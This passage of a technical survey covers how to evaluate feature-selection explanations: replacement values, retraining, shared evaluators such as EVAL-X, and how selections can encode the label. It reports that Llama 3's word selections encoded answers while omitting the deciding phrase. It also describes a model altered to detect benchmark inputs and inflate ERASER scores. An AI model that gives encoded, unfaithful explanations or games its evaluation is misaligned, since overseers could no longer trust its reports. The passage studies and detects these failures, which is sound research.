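To use the frozen model, the experimenter replaces the unselected features of each test input and runs the model on the result. Using a new model takes more work because the experimenter must also apply the selection method to the training inputs, mask the unselected features, train a new predictor on what is left and test it on inputs masked in the same way. For a shared evaluator, the experimenter trains one model on random masks and uses it to score every method. Only methods such as L2X and INVASE train their own predictor, so this option can't be used to score LIME or a gradient. The new model and a jointly trained predictor can also learn to infer the label from which features were selected, a problem the next section discusses.

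### What replaces the hidden features

Most models require a value for every feature, so hiding a feature from a frozen model means giving it some other value. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when income plus savings is at least 100, in thousands of dollars. Applicants' savings are spread evenly between 0 and 120, whatever their income. One applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 70, so the model approves the loan. A selection method picks income as the feature that mattered, so the experimenter hides savings. If the experimenter replaces savings with zero, the total is 50 and the model refuses. With the average savings of 60, the total is 110 and the model approves. If the experimenter draws many values from the full range of savings, the model approves 58% of the time. The same selection scores 0%, 100% or 58%, depending on the replacement.

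Some real applicants have no savings and are bad risks, so zero is not a neutral value here. In images, zero means black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the average colour if preprocessing has subtracted the average from every pixel. Blurring a region looks more natural than blacking it out, but it hides less, since a blurred sky is still blue.

Sampling the hidden values has the best theoretical justification. Write x_S for the selected values and x_H for the hidden ones. By the law of total probability,

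p(y | x_S) = Σ p(x_H | x_S) · p(y | x_S, x_H), where the sum runs over the possible hidden values.

If the model's outputs are the true probabilities and the experimenter draws the hidden features x_H from their true distribution given the selected features x_S, the model's average output is exactly the probability of the label given x_S. Senetaire and colleagues call this method multiple imputation, and they classify L2X, INVASE and REAL-X as methods that fill in zeros instead. Sampling requires a model of how the features vary together and many passes through the predictor for each input. For photographs, the experimenter needs a generative model to fill in the hidden pixels. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) point out in *Activation-Deactivation* that this adds another black box.

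Any cruder replacement produces inputs unlike the training data. The earlier model that classified by the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, where x₂ always equals x₃, gives the same answer on every real input as a model that uses only x₁, so no test on real data can distinguish them. Once zero replaces x₃, their answers can differ. Hase and colleagues argued in 2021 that scores on such inputs depend partly on arbitrary factors like a network's random initial weights. They proposed training the model on both masked and whole inputs, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. This works for a model still in development, but a bank that retrained the model it already uses would be explaining a different one. A later procedure, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and uses the copy for evaluation, leaving the original unchanged.

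Chanchal and colleagues used 150 ImageNet photographs to measure how much the replacement matters. They compared LIME, Grad-CAM (which scores regions by the gradients at a late layer of the network) and their group's ReX, which masks parts of the image to find the pixels responsible for the classification. ReX's search algorithm then used each method's scores to find a small set of pixels that kept the original class with at least 90% of the original confidence. The study therefore fixed the performance and let the number of pixels vary, the reverse of a matched-size comparison.

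They also tried to avoid replacement values with their program ConvAD, which leaves the image unchanged and sets the network's internal activations for the hidden regions to zero as they pass through the layers. The table shows the average share of the image that each method needed with the RegNetY classifier.

| Hidden pixels | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with zero | 6.3% | 7.2% | 10.5% |
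| Replaced with the average | 6.7% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Replaced with the minimum | 10.2% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| Replaced with the maximum | 9.7% | 25.1% | 13.0% |
| Deactivated by ConvAD | 15.9% | 14.6% | 27.6% |

With zero, LIME needs fewer pixels than Grad-CAM, but with the minimum or maximum it needs almost twice as many. With ConvAD, LIME needs the fewest of all. An evaluation using only one row could therefore produce any of three rankings.

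ReX and LIME also calculate their scores from masked images, so the replacement value affects both their scores and the test, and their columns combine the two effects. Grad-CAM calculates its scores from the whole image, so the replacement value can't change which pixels it ranks highest, and its results change only because the test does. On another classifier, ResNet-50, the test required 27.5% of the image with the same Grad-CAM scores when hidden pixels were set to zero, and 51.4% when they were set to the maximum.

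Chanchal and colleagues prefer ConvAD because its pixel sets usually kept their class more often when pasted onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds, and because no replacement value was best for every classifier and dataset. But ConvAD's sets were also larger, two and a half times the size of the zero-filled ones for ReX on RegNetY, and a larger set should keep its class more easily when the background changes. ConvAD also works only on convolutional networks, and some information leaks where a convolution straddles the border between visible and hidden pixels. Running the test with two or three replacements is more practical for a comparison with a frozen model. If the ranking changes between replacements, the experiment has not shown which method is better.

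### Retraining, and the difference between sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test inputs, because the new model trains on masked inputs too. ROAR ("remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues, 2019) removes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the rest and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall counts in the method's favour. FRESH, a 2020 procedure for text, instead keeps only the words that a method selected and trains a new classifier on them, so higher accuracy counts in the method's favour.

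FRESH thus tests sufficiency, which is how well the selected features predict the target on their own. ROAR tests comprehensiveness, which is how much worse the prediction becomes without them. (Some papers define sufficiency as the loss from using only the selection, in which case lower is better.)

The two can rank equal-sized selections differently when features duplicate each other. For example, a shop sells eight products, one for each combination of four colours and two sizes, all equally common. Its table has columns for the colour code, the colour's name and the size. One method selects the colour code, and another selects the size.

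| Selected column | Accuracy from the selection alone | Accuracy without it | Fall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour code | 50% | 100% | 0 points |
| Size | 25% | 50% | 50 points |

The colour code scores better on sufficiency, because it narrows eight products to two, while the size narrows them only to four. The size scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the colour code loses no information while the colour's name is still there. Both results are correct. A shop that can record only one column should record the colour, but a shop that has all the columns and is deciding which to drop should keep the size.

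These figures assume a retrained evaluator. If the shop's existing model uses the colour code but not the colour's name, removing the code leaves that model with only the size, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. Under ROAR, accuracy would not fall, because the retrained model learns to use the name instead. A small fall under ROAR therefore means the information is also available elsewhere in the input, and the original model may still have used the removed feature.

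Methods can also differ in which of the two they optimise. L2X optimises sufficiency. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, train a selector to choose the image patches that leave the model least able to predict its own answer from the rest. In the shop, L2X's objective is the information that the column gives about the product, which is two bits for the colour code and one for the size. Panda and colleagues maximise the information that a column adds to the remaining columns, which is zero for the colour code and one bit for the size. (Their derivation assumes that patches don't depend on each other, and duplicated columns violate that.)

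Their method also did well on sufficiency, although its selector was trained for comprehensiveness. In tests on handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR photographs, at three sizes each, it agreed with the original model more often than L2X did in eight of the nine comparisons. The evaluator may have favored their method. It was the original model with hidden patches set to zero, which their selector had also queried during training, whereas L2X trained against a separate predictor. Using a new evaluator for both methods would have removed any such advantage.

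### One evaluator for every method

The shared evaluator avoids both unfamiliar inputs and a separate training run for each method. Jethani and colleagues introduced one called EVAL-X, which works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. Draw a random mask for each example, keeping each feature with probability one half.
3. Replace the dropped features with a marker that never occurs as a real value.
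4. Adjust the evaluator to raise the log-probability it gives the correct labels, and repeat with new batches until it stops improving.
5. Freeze the evaluator and use it to score every method's selections.

To evaluate explanations of a model instead of the data, the experimenter replaces the labels with the model's outputs.

The random masks make the scores comparable. Each mask is independent of the input, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can improve its predictions only by using the visible values, x_S. For any mask, the best prediction is p(y | x_S). The training objective averages over all masks, so an evaluator flexible enough to make the best prediction for each one gives the correct probability for any subset a method might select.

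A real evaluator has to share its capacity among a huge number of feature subsets. Jethani and colleagues checked how much this affects the scores on their synthetic tables, whose eleven columns have 2,048 possible subsets. They trained a separate model for every subset and scored each method's selections with the matching models. EVAL-X gave a lower AUROC than the separate models in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.027. They conclude that the trend among the methods is the same, and REAL-X came first with both evaluators on all three datasets. But on the first dataset, L2X led INVASE by 0.742 to 0.740 with EVAL-X, while INVASE led by 0.767 to 0.759 with the separate models. An evaluator's scores can't rank two methods that differ by less than its error.

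The error may be larger on images. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and EVAL-X's training masks are equally likely to keep any subset of them. Almost all subsets contain about half of the pixels, so the masks keep 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that keeps 10% of the pixels, or 78, is 22 standard deviations below the average and will almost certainly never appear in training. EVAL-X therefore has to extrapolate at a 10% budget, although it was meant to solve that problem.

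The experimenter can easily fix this by first drawing a selection rate at random from a range that covers all the budgets, then drawing a mask with that rate. The argument above still holds, because it needs only that the masks are independent of the inputs and that every subset has some chance of appearing. If a method selects one compact region, some of the training masks should also be compact, since scattered pixels show the outline of the whole image and a single region does not. To check the shared evaluator, the experimenter can take a few fixed masks at the budget, train a separate model for each, and compare each model's accuracy with the shared evaluator's on the same mask.

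Jethani and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show how far a method's own predictor can differ from a shared evaluator. In the table, BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains its selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X came first with its own predictor and last with EVAL-X, where its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It had selected a single pixel from each image. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the 96% accuracy with its own predictor must have come from something other than the pixel's value. The other gaps are harder to interpret. EVAL-X's training included few small masks, which may have lowered every score in its column. The selections also differed in size, because Jethani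 and colleagues gave each method the smallest selection that kept its own predictor within 5% of the accuracy on whole images. REAL-X also had an advantage because its predictor trains on the same kind of random masks as EVAL-X. L2X's result is still poor despite these problems, but they make the exact margins among the other three methods unreliable.

### Accuracy, log-likelihood and agreement

The ranking of two methods can also depend on whether the experimenter measures accuracy or log-likelihood, even with the same evaluator. Accuracy is how often the evaluator's top class is correct. Log-likelihood is the average log probability the evaluator assigns to the correct class, so it also reflects confidence.

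Suppose an evaluator predicts one of two labels for each of ten inputs. Using the features from selection A, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on nine inputs and 0.45 on the tenth. Using those from selection B, it gives the correct label 0.95 on eight inputs and 0.45 on two. A has the higher accuracy, 90% to 80%, but B has a much better average log-likelihood, −0.20 compared with −0.62, because the evaluator's probabilities under A are all close to 0.5. Accuracy suits a user who will act only on the top class, while log-likelihood better measures how much information the features give about the label. However, a few confident errors can dominate the log-likelihood. An input whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9, as much as 11 typical inputs under A.

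Agreement measures how often the evaluator's top class matches the original model's, so it can differ from accuracy against the true labels. Panda and colleagues' model distinguished birds from trucks in CIFAR photographs with 94% accuracy. With 40% of the pixels, their method kept the model's answer for 78% of images. If the model was also 94% accurate across all the images in that test, accuracy against the true labels could be anywhere from 72% to 84%, depending on how many of the disagreements corrected the model's mistakes.

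Like accuracy, agreement doesn't measure the model's confidence. Panda and colleagues therefore also measured how much more probability the model gave its original answer from the selected patches than from the same number of random ones. With 40% of the pixels, the model kept its original answer more often with Grad-CAM's patches than with L2X's (agreement of 0.71 versus 0.66), but L2X had the larger probability gain (0.101 versus 0.088). Subtracting the random patches' probability lowers both methods' scores by the same amount on average, so it can't have caused the reversal. The model evidently gave its original answer slightly more probability, on average, with L2X's patches.

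The random patches also serve as the uninformed baseline. On pictures of T-shirts and shoes, Grad-CAM's agreement rose from 0.589 with four patches to 0.679 with eight, but its probability gain fell from −0.113 to −0.196. The negative gains mean that random patches did better than Grad-CAM's at both sizes, and by a wider margin with eight patches.

### Checking whether the ranking depends on the evaluator

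Repeating the comparison with a second, quite different evaluator can show whether a ranking depends on the evaluator. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019) did this in *LassoNet* for methods that select one set of columns for a whole dataset. LassoNet is a neural network that gives each feature a direct linear connection to the output, with an L1 penalty on those connections. A feature can enter the hidden layer only if its direct connection is not zero.

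Lemhadri and colleagues compared LassoNet with three other methods on six datasets, with each method selecting 50 features. They discarded the network that LassoNet had trained during selection and trained two evaluators from scratch on each set of features. One was a neural network with a single hidden layer, whose width they chose on validation data. The other was a set of 50 randomised decision trees. The trees are an important check because the neural network resembles LassoNet, so it might give an advantage to features that suit such networks.

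The table shows accuracy on three of the datasets: ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters), COIL-20 (photographs of 20 objects) and the mouse data (protein levels). The Fisher score ranks features by how well each separates the classes, HSIC-Lasso selects features by their nonlinear relationships with the label, and principal feature analysis (PFA) uses principal components.

| Dataset | Evaluator | Fisher score | HSIC-Lasso | PFA | LassoNet |
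|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | Network | 79.3% | 87.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| ISOLET | Trees | 81.8% | 88.8% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| COIL-20 | Network | 98.6% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| COIL-20 | Trees | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Mouse proteins | Network | 94.4% | 95.8% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Mouse proteins | Trees | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

All four methods kept their order on ISOLET, clothing images and smartphone sensor data. On ISOLET, though, LassoNet's lead over HSIC-Lasso shrank from 0.8 to 0.3 points, so the check supports the order more strongly than the size of the lead. On COIL-20, the winner changed from LassoNet to the Fisher score, and on the mouse data, PFA went from last to joint first.

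We can't learn much about the methods from either change. The COIL-20 test set has 288 images, so a lead of 0.3 points is about one image. The mouse data has only 77 columns, so a method that keeps 50 of them is unlikely to do badly. With the trees, all four methods were within 0.1 points of each other. Keeping fewer features would have tested the ranking better in both cases.

Two evaluators can agree because they share a weakness, so the second should differ from the first in whatever way is in doubt. The network and the trees were both trained on the selected features, so their agreement doesn't show that a frozen model would give the same ranking. If the aim is to explain an existing model, it is better to use the frozen model, tested with more than one replacement value for the unselected features, and a shared evaluator trained to predict that model's outputs.

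## When the choice of features gives away the answer

A budget limits how many feature values a method can show, but the method can also convey information through its choice of features. A method that keeps one pixel of a 784-pixel image has 784 options, so its choice can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. If training assigns one pixel to each digit, say the top-left corner to 0 and its neighbour to 1, the selector can work out the digit from the whole image and pass the answer to the predictor through the pixel's position, whatever its brightness. Other common budgets allow the choice to carry more information. Choosing four of 49 patches can carry 17.7 bits, and choosing ten words from a 231-word review can carry about 56 bits.

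This explains how L2X's own predictor could identify digits from one pixel when Jethani and colleagues' shared evaluator did little better than chance. Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixel as black background, which looks the same for every digit.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that such codes are the best solution for some training objectives. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with the number of features selected. Under these conditions, a selector and predictor trained together do best with at most one feature per input, because extra features would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. When the label is uncertain, the code can also convey confidence. With 784 pixels and ten digits, for example, each digit could have 78 pixels, one for each level of certainty.

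The number of selected features can also reveal the label. If two classes are equally common and a method selects five features for every input of one class and fifteen for every input of the other, it averages ten. It would pass a check on average size, yet a predictor could get every label right by counting the selected features. BASE-X, the jointly trained version of REAL-X, did something similar with handwritten digits, marking some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none. Requiring exactly k features for every input prevents this, but the method can still encode the label in the positions of those features.

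Jethani and colleagues found similar gaps on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the shared evaluator, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether the selected parts showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57. The selections were not matched in size, so the ranking may partly reflect how much of each X-ray the radiologists could see.

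### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues call a selection encoding if the fact that the method chose those features helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows the features' values. Write v for a subset of the features, x_v for their values and E_v for an indicator that is 1 when the method selects exactly v. The method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

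p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v).

The left side is the label's probability for someone who sees the values and knows that the method chose them. The right side is its probability for someone who sees the same values without knowing how they were chosen.

Encoding requires that the visible values leave some doubt about whether the method would have selected those features, and that the selection change the probability of the label. A method that always selects the same features fails the first condition. A method that switches between features according to random noise fails the second, because the noise is unrelated to the label.

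Puli and colleagues describe three forms of encoding, including position-based encoding, in which the values of the selected features are irrelevant. For example, a method might show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely.

In prediction-based encoding, the method predicts the answer from the whole input and then shows the feature that best suggests that answer. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," it shows "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great", even though "not great" is the part that describes the film.

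In marginal encoding, an explanation leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether a patient with chest pain will survive, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A method that shows only the scan or only the X-ray reveals something about the troponin result without showing it. A doctor who sees only the selection can't tell why that image mattered.

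### An example with three coin flips

Puli and colleagues use a small example to show why a tight budget favours encoding. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. The label equals a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, in each case with probability 0.9. The shared evaluator gives the correct probability of the label for any set of visible values.

Suppose the method always shows a. When c = 1, the label matches a in 90% of cases, and when c = 0, it matches by chance in 50%. The accuracy is therefore ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 70%. The evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches a, so the average log score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61.

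Now suppose the method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The visible value matches the label 90% of the time, but the evaluator has no access to c or to the method's rule for choosing a feature, so it still gives the matching label a probability of 0.7. The score is therefore 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44.

If the method shows c as well, the evaluator knows that the other visible feature is the relevant one and raises the probability to 0.9. The score is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. This selection doesn't encode, because anyone who sees c can work out which other feature the method would show. The table adds two more fixed selections.

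| Selection | Features shown | Accuracy | Log score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1 | 50% | −0.69 | No |
| Always a | 1 | 70% | −0.61 | No |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 1 | 90% | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a and c | 2 | 70% | −0.51 | No |
| c, with a if c = 1, otherwise b | 2 | 90% | −0.33 | No |

With one feature allowed, no honest method can score above −0.61, because one coin can make a label at most 70% likely when the choice of coin adds no information. An experimenter who limits every method to one feature and picks the highest score will therefore pick the encoding method, which even outscores the honest selection that always shows a and c. With two features allowed, the best honest selection scores highest, because it can show both c and the feature that c points to.

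An L1 penalty has a similar effect. With a penalty of λ per feature, the best two-feature selection scores −0.33 − 2λ and the switching selection scores −0.44 − λ, so the switching selection wins once λ exceeds about 0.12. If the predictor is trained with the selector, it can learn that c = 1 whenever a is selected. This raises the switching selection's score before the penalty to −0.33, so encoding wins at any positive λ.

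### Which evaluations detect encoding

Puli and colleagues say that an evaluation weakly detects encoding if no encoding method can achieve the best possible score, and strongly detects it if every non-encoding method scores above every encoding method. Strong detection matters when a budget keeps all methods below the best possible score.

ROAR fails even the weak test. In the coin example, removing the coin that the switching method selects leaves b and c when c = 1, and a and c when c = 0. In either case, the remaining coins carry no information about the label, so a retrained classifier can only guess. This is the largest drop in accuracy ROAR can measure, so the method gets the best possible score even though it never selects c.

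Puli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about FRESH, which they analyse as another test of what remains after the selection is removed. FRESH as originally proposed instead trains a classifier on the selected words, but that version also fails. A classifier trained on the one value the switching method selects learns that this value matches the label 90% of the time. Its log score is −0.33, the same as that of a classifier given all three coins.

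EVAL-X, the shared evaluator, passes the weak test when the experimenter uses log scores. A method gets the best score only if the selected values alone give the same label probabilities as the whole input, in which case the choice of features adds no further information about the label. But EVAL-X fails the strong test because it scores the switching method higher (−0.44) than the honest method that always shows feature *a* (−0.61).

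EVAL-X can also fail the weak test when it uses accuracy instead of log scores. The switching method and the best two-feature selection both have 90% accuracy. In simulations with five features, Puli and colleagues found several encoding methods that matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC.

Their own evaluation, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X log score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X log score − α × leak.

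The leak is the average mutual information between the label and the indicator E_v, given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. To estimate it, the experimenter trains a classifier to predict, from the values of a given set of features, whether the method selected that set. The classifier sometimes also receives the label. If the label improves its predictions, the selection contains information about the label that the values don't.

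In the coin example, the switching method's leak is 0.10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Any α above about 1.7 makes that method score lower than the one that always shows a. Puli and colleagues used α = 20, which lowers the switching method's score from −0.44 to −2.48. The methods with no leak keep the same scores.

STRIPE-X also has a natural cut-off. If the evaluator's probabilities are correct, a selection that isn't encoding scores at least as well as guessing from how common each label is. With two equally common labels, guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so a method that scores lower must be encoding, unless estimation error explains the difference.

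### Tests on images and a language model

Puli and colleagues tested these evaluations on images made of four patches. The two left patches showed a colour, and the two right patches each showed a cat or a dog. The label was the top animal if the colour was blue and the bottom animal if it was red. In the table, higher scores are better, and 0.69 under ROAR means the retrained classifier did no better than guessing.

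| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likely label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the likely label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

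The last three selections encode the answer in their choice of features. ROAR gave two of them the same score as the best non-encoding selection, and EVAL-X scored those two higher than always showing the bottom animal. STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69 and both non-encoding selections above it.

REAL-X can also encode, although its designers built it to prevent this. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it showed only the animal that the colour indicated for every image in the dataset. When limited to one feature in the simulations, it made the corresponding choice for at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from learning a private code, but the selector still gets a better score by using the colour without showing it. Jethani and colleagues had found that REAL-X always selected the column that determined which others mattered, but in that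 test it could select as many columns as the penalty made worthwhile.

Puli and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3 on 10,000 artificial film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to give the sentiment about the film and select the words that explained its answer. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, which determined whether the adjectives were reversed.

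For the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, the EVAL-X score was −0.50 and the leak was 0.114. The STRIPE-X score was therefore −0.50 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78, far below the −0.69 cut-off. The model was prompted to include all the words it had looked at, but also to use as few words as possible. The second instruction worked like a tight budget and may have encouraged the model to leave out the ending. The experiment used one model, one prompt and one artificial type of review, so it shows that a language model's explanations can encode, but not how often they do.

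### Weaknesses of the penalty

Puli and colleagues chose the weight of 20 because it ranked the known encoding methods below the known non-encoding ones in their experiments, not on theoretical grounds. Their theorem guarantees that for any given pair of an encoding and a non-encoding method, a large enough weight exists to rank the encoding one lower, but smaller leaks may need larger weights.

In the image test, the penalty weight was only just large enough to detect one of the encoding methods. The penalty lowered the score of the method that showed only the animal by 0.46 points, which implies an estimated leak of 0.023. With a weight of 10, the method would have scored −0.64, above the cut-off. An ideal network that always recognised the animals would have given an estimate of 0.216, about nine times as large. The large weight partly made up for this underestimate.

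A large weight also magnifies errors in the other direction. The best honest selection has no leak but still lost 0.04 points to the penalty. That was harmless here, but an honest method with an estimated leak of 0.02 would lose 0.4 points.

Errors in the shared evaluator can also give high scores to explanations that encode the label. Puli and colleagues give an example with two noise features that are unrelated to the label. A badly fitted evaluator predicts 1 when given only the first noise feature and 0 when given only the second. A method with access to the label can get a perfect EVAL-X score by selecting the first when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0. The proof that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding doesn't apply here because it assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are correct.

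Users may not always want strong detection, which requires every non-encoding selection to score above every encoding one, even if the non-encoding selection is useless. In the coin example, always showing c reveals nothing about the label, but it scores −0.69, better than the switching method's −2.48. Some users would reasonably prefer the switching method. A doctor who already has the troponin result may only need to know which image to open first, and someone who asks which adjective describes the film should get only the adjective.

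Encoding matters more when the user will treat unselected features as irrelevant, for example when deciding which tests a hospital can stop running or whether a lender used a forbidden column. I would report the EVAL-X score and the leak separately, because a single score doesn't show whether a method did badly by encoding or by choosing uninformative features.

### Gaming text benchmarks

Optimising a selection for an evaluation can also produce encoding. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested this on film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They built two selection methods that take only the predicted label from the model, and checked whether EVAL-X would detect them. They counted a method as detected if its accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% below the model's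 own 92.5%.

Their first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews, then selects the words in the review that are most typical of the model's predicted label. With one word per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5%, so the method was easy to expose. Accuracy was 83.7% with ten words, just inside the limit, and 92.4% with a hundred.

The second method searches for a single word that makes EVAL-X predict the same label as the model. With access to the evaluator's weights, it can match the model's accuracy exactly. Without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator and combined their votes, which gave 91.0% accuracy with a hundred words.

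The word-counting method is more informative than L2X's black pixel, since a word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. But it shows only evidence that supports the model's prediction. If a review praises the acting and condemns the plot, the method shows the praise when the model predicts positive and the criticism when it predicts negative. It also doesn't show which words the model used. Hsia and colleagues measured only accuracy and AUROC, which can miss encoding that log scores detect, so their results don't show how well these methods would have done on log scores.

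Hsia and colleagues also gamed ERASER, a benchmark that measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the change in a frozen model's confidence. Here they changed the model instead of the selections, adding a detector that classifies a text as a complete review, a selection or the words left after removing a selection. The modified model returns the original model's output for complete reviews, full confidence in the predicted label for selections, and zero confidence in that label for the remaining words.

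The predictions on complete reviews stayed the same, but the scores rose sharply. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method's selections rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words, the sum of the two scores, which can't exceed 1, rose from −0.05 to 0.77. Random words therefore had a higher sum with the altered model than LIME's selections had with the original model (0.37).

This trick requires someone to alter the model, so it can't affect a comparison that tests every method on the same original model. It is a danger for leaderboards where entrants submit both a model and its explanations.

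### When the shape of the mask gives away the label

The shape of a mask can also make a score misleading even when the method has selected the right features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method selects the object, and ROAR removes it. The retrained classifier can still predict the label from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the method a bad score.

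Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I is mutual information. The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals on its own. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. If a special colour marks the removed pixels, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

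Their remedy, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the removal harder to detect. ROAD also needs no retraining, so it takes up to 99% less computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers alongside the usual pixel insertion and deletion tests, because those tests can leak information through the shape of the removed pixels.

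Hiding the mask doesn't prevent marginal encoding. In the coin example, the switching method's mask reveals c, but c alone gives no information about the label, so I(C; M) is zero. The method's advantage comes from the mask and the visible value together.

Since 2019, work on text has used the term "degeneration" for a selector and predictor settling on meaningless patterns. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that this can happen even if the original data contains no misleading correlations. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the selector chose a single full stop to explain a positive beer review. If the selector picks full stops more often from positive reviews than from negative ones, the predictor can learn to treat them as a sign of a positive review.

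Another of their experiments is weaker evidence of encoding. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without regard to the label, then trained a predictor on the selections. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones. If the selector had encoded the label in its selections, the code should have worked on new reviews too, so the predictor had probably memorised the training fragments.

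To fix this problem, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second selector that looks for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select one from a negative review. They then train the predictor to favour no label when it is given whatever the attacker selects. They report better results than recent rationale methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

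### Checking a comparison for encoding

A first check that takes little compute is to train a classifier on the masks alone, without the feature values. If it predicts the label well, the number or positions of the selected features reveal something about the label. This would expose L2X's pixel code and the method that selects five features for one class and fifteen for the other. But the check can also raise a false alarm. When the label is an object's position, a mask that just selects the object predicts the label, but adds nothing to what the visible object already shows. The check also misses the switching method in the coin example, because that method's masks predict the label no better than chance.

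A better check compares the shared evaluator with a new model trained on the method's selections, using a marker for hidden features so that the mask is part of its input. Both are scored on the same selections. If both are ideal, the new model's log score minus the shared evaluator's measures how much information about the answer the choice of features adds to their values. The difference is zero for a method whose choice of features doesn't give away the answer. For the switching method, the scores are −0.33 and −0.44, and the difference is about 0.12 when calculated before rounding. Accuracy would not reveal this difference, since both evaluators are right 90% of the time.

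Real evaluators have errors, so the experimenter should also run this check on a fixed selection of the same size. A fixed selection can't encode the answer, so any gap between the two evaluators measures estimation error.

If a method encodes, repeating the test with a larger budget can help show why. The method should start to select the hidden feature once it has room if the budget is the cause, but extra room may not help if the cause is joint training. In one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets, L2X could select four columns. For half of the inputs, only three columns were relevant, including the one that determined which others mattered. If L2X had selected that column whenever it had room, it would have done so for at least 50% of inputs, but it did so for only 24%.

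## Testing whether a difference between methods is real

Even if one method beats another at a matched size, without encoding, its lead may be due to chance, so repeated runs are used to measure how much the results vary. A method may also beat its rivals but do no better than a trivial rule, which can be checked by including trivial rules as baselines.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What a method shows by beating it |
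|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size | Its score doesn't come from size alone |
| One subset of the same size for all inputs | Choosing separately for each input helps |
| A simple rule, such as the image's centre or the text's first k words | It finds something that the rule misses |
| All features | The evaluator predicts better without the dropped features |

The random subsets should have the same shape as the method's selections, whether scattered or compact.

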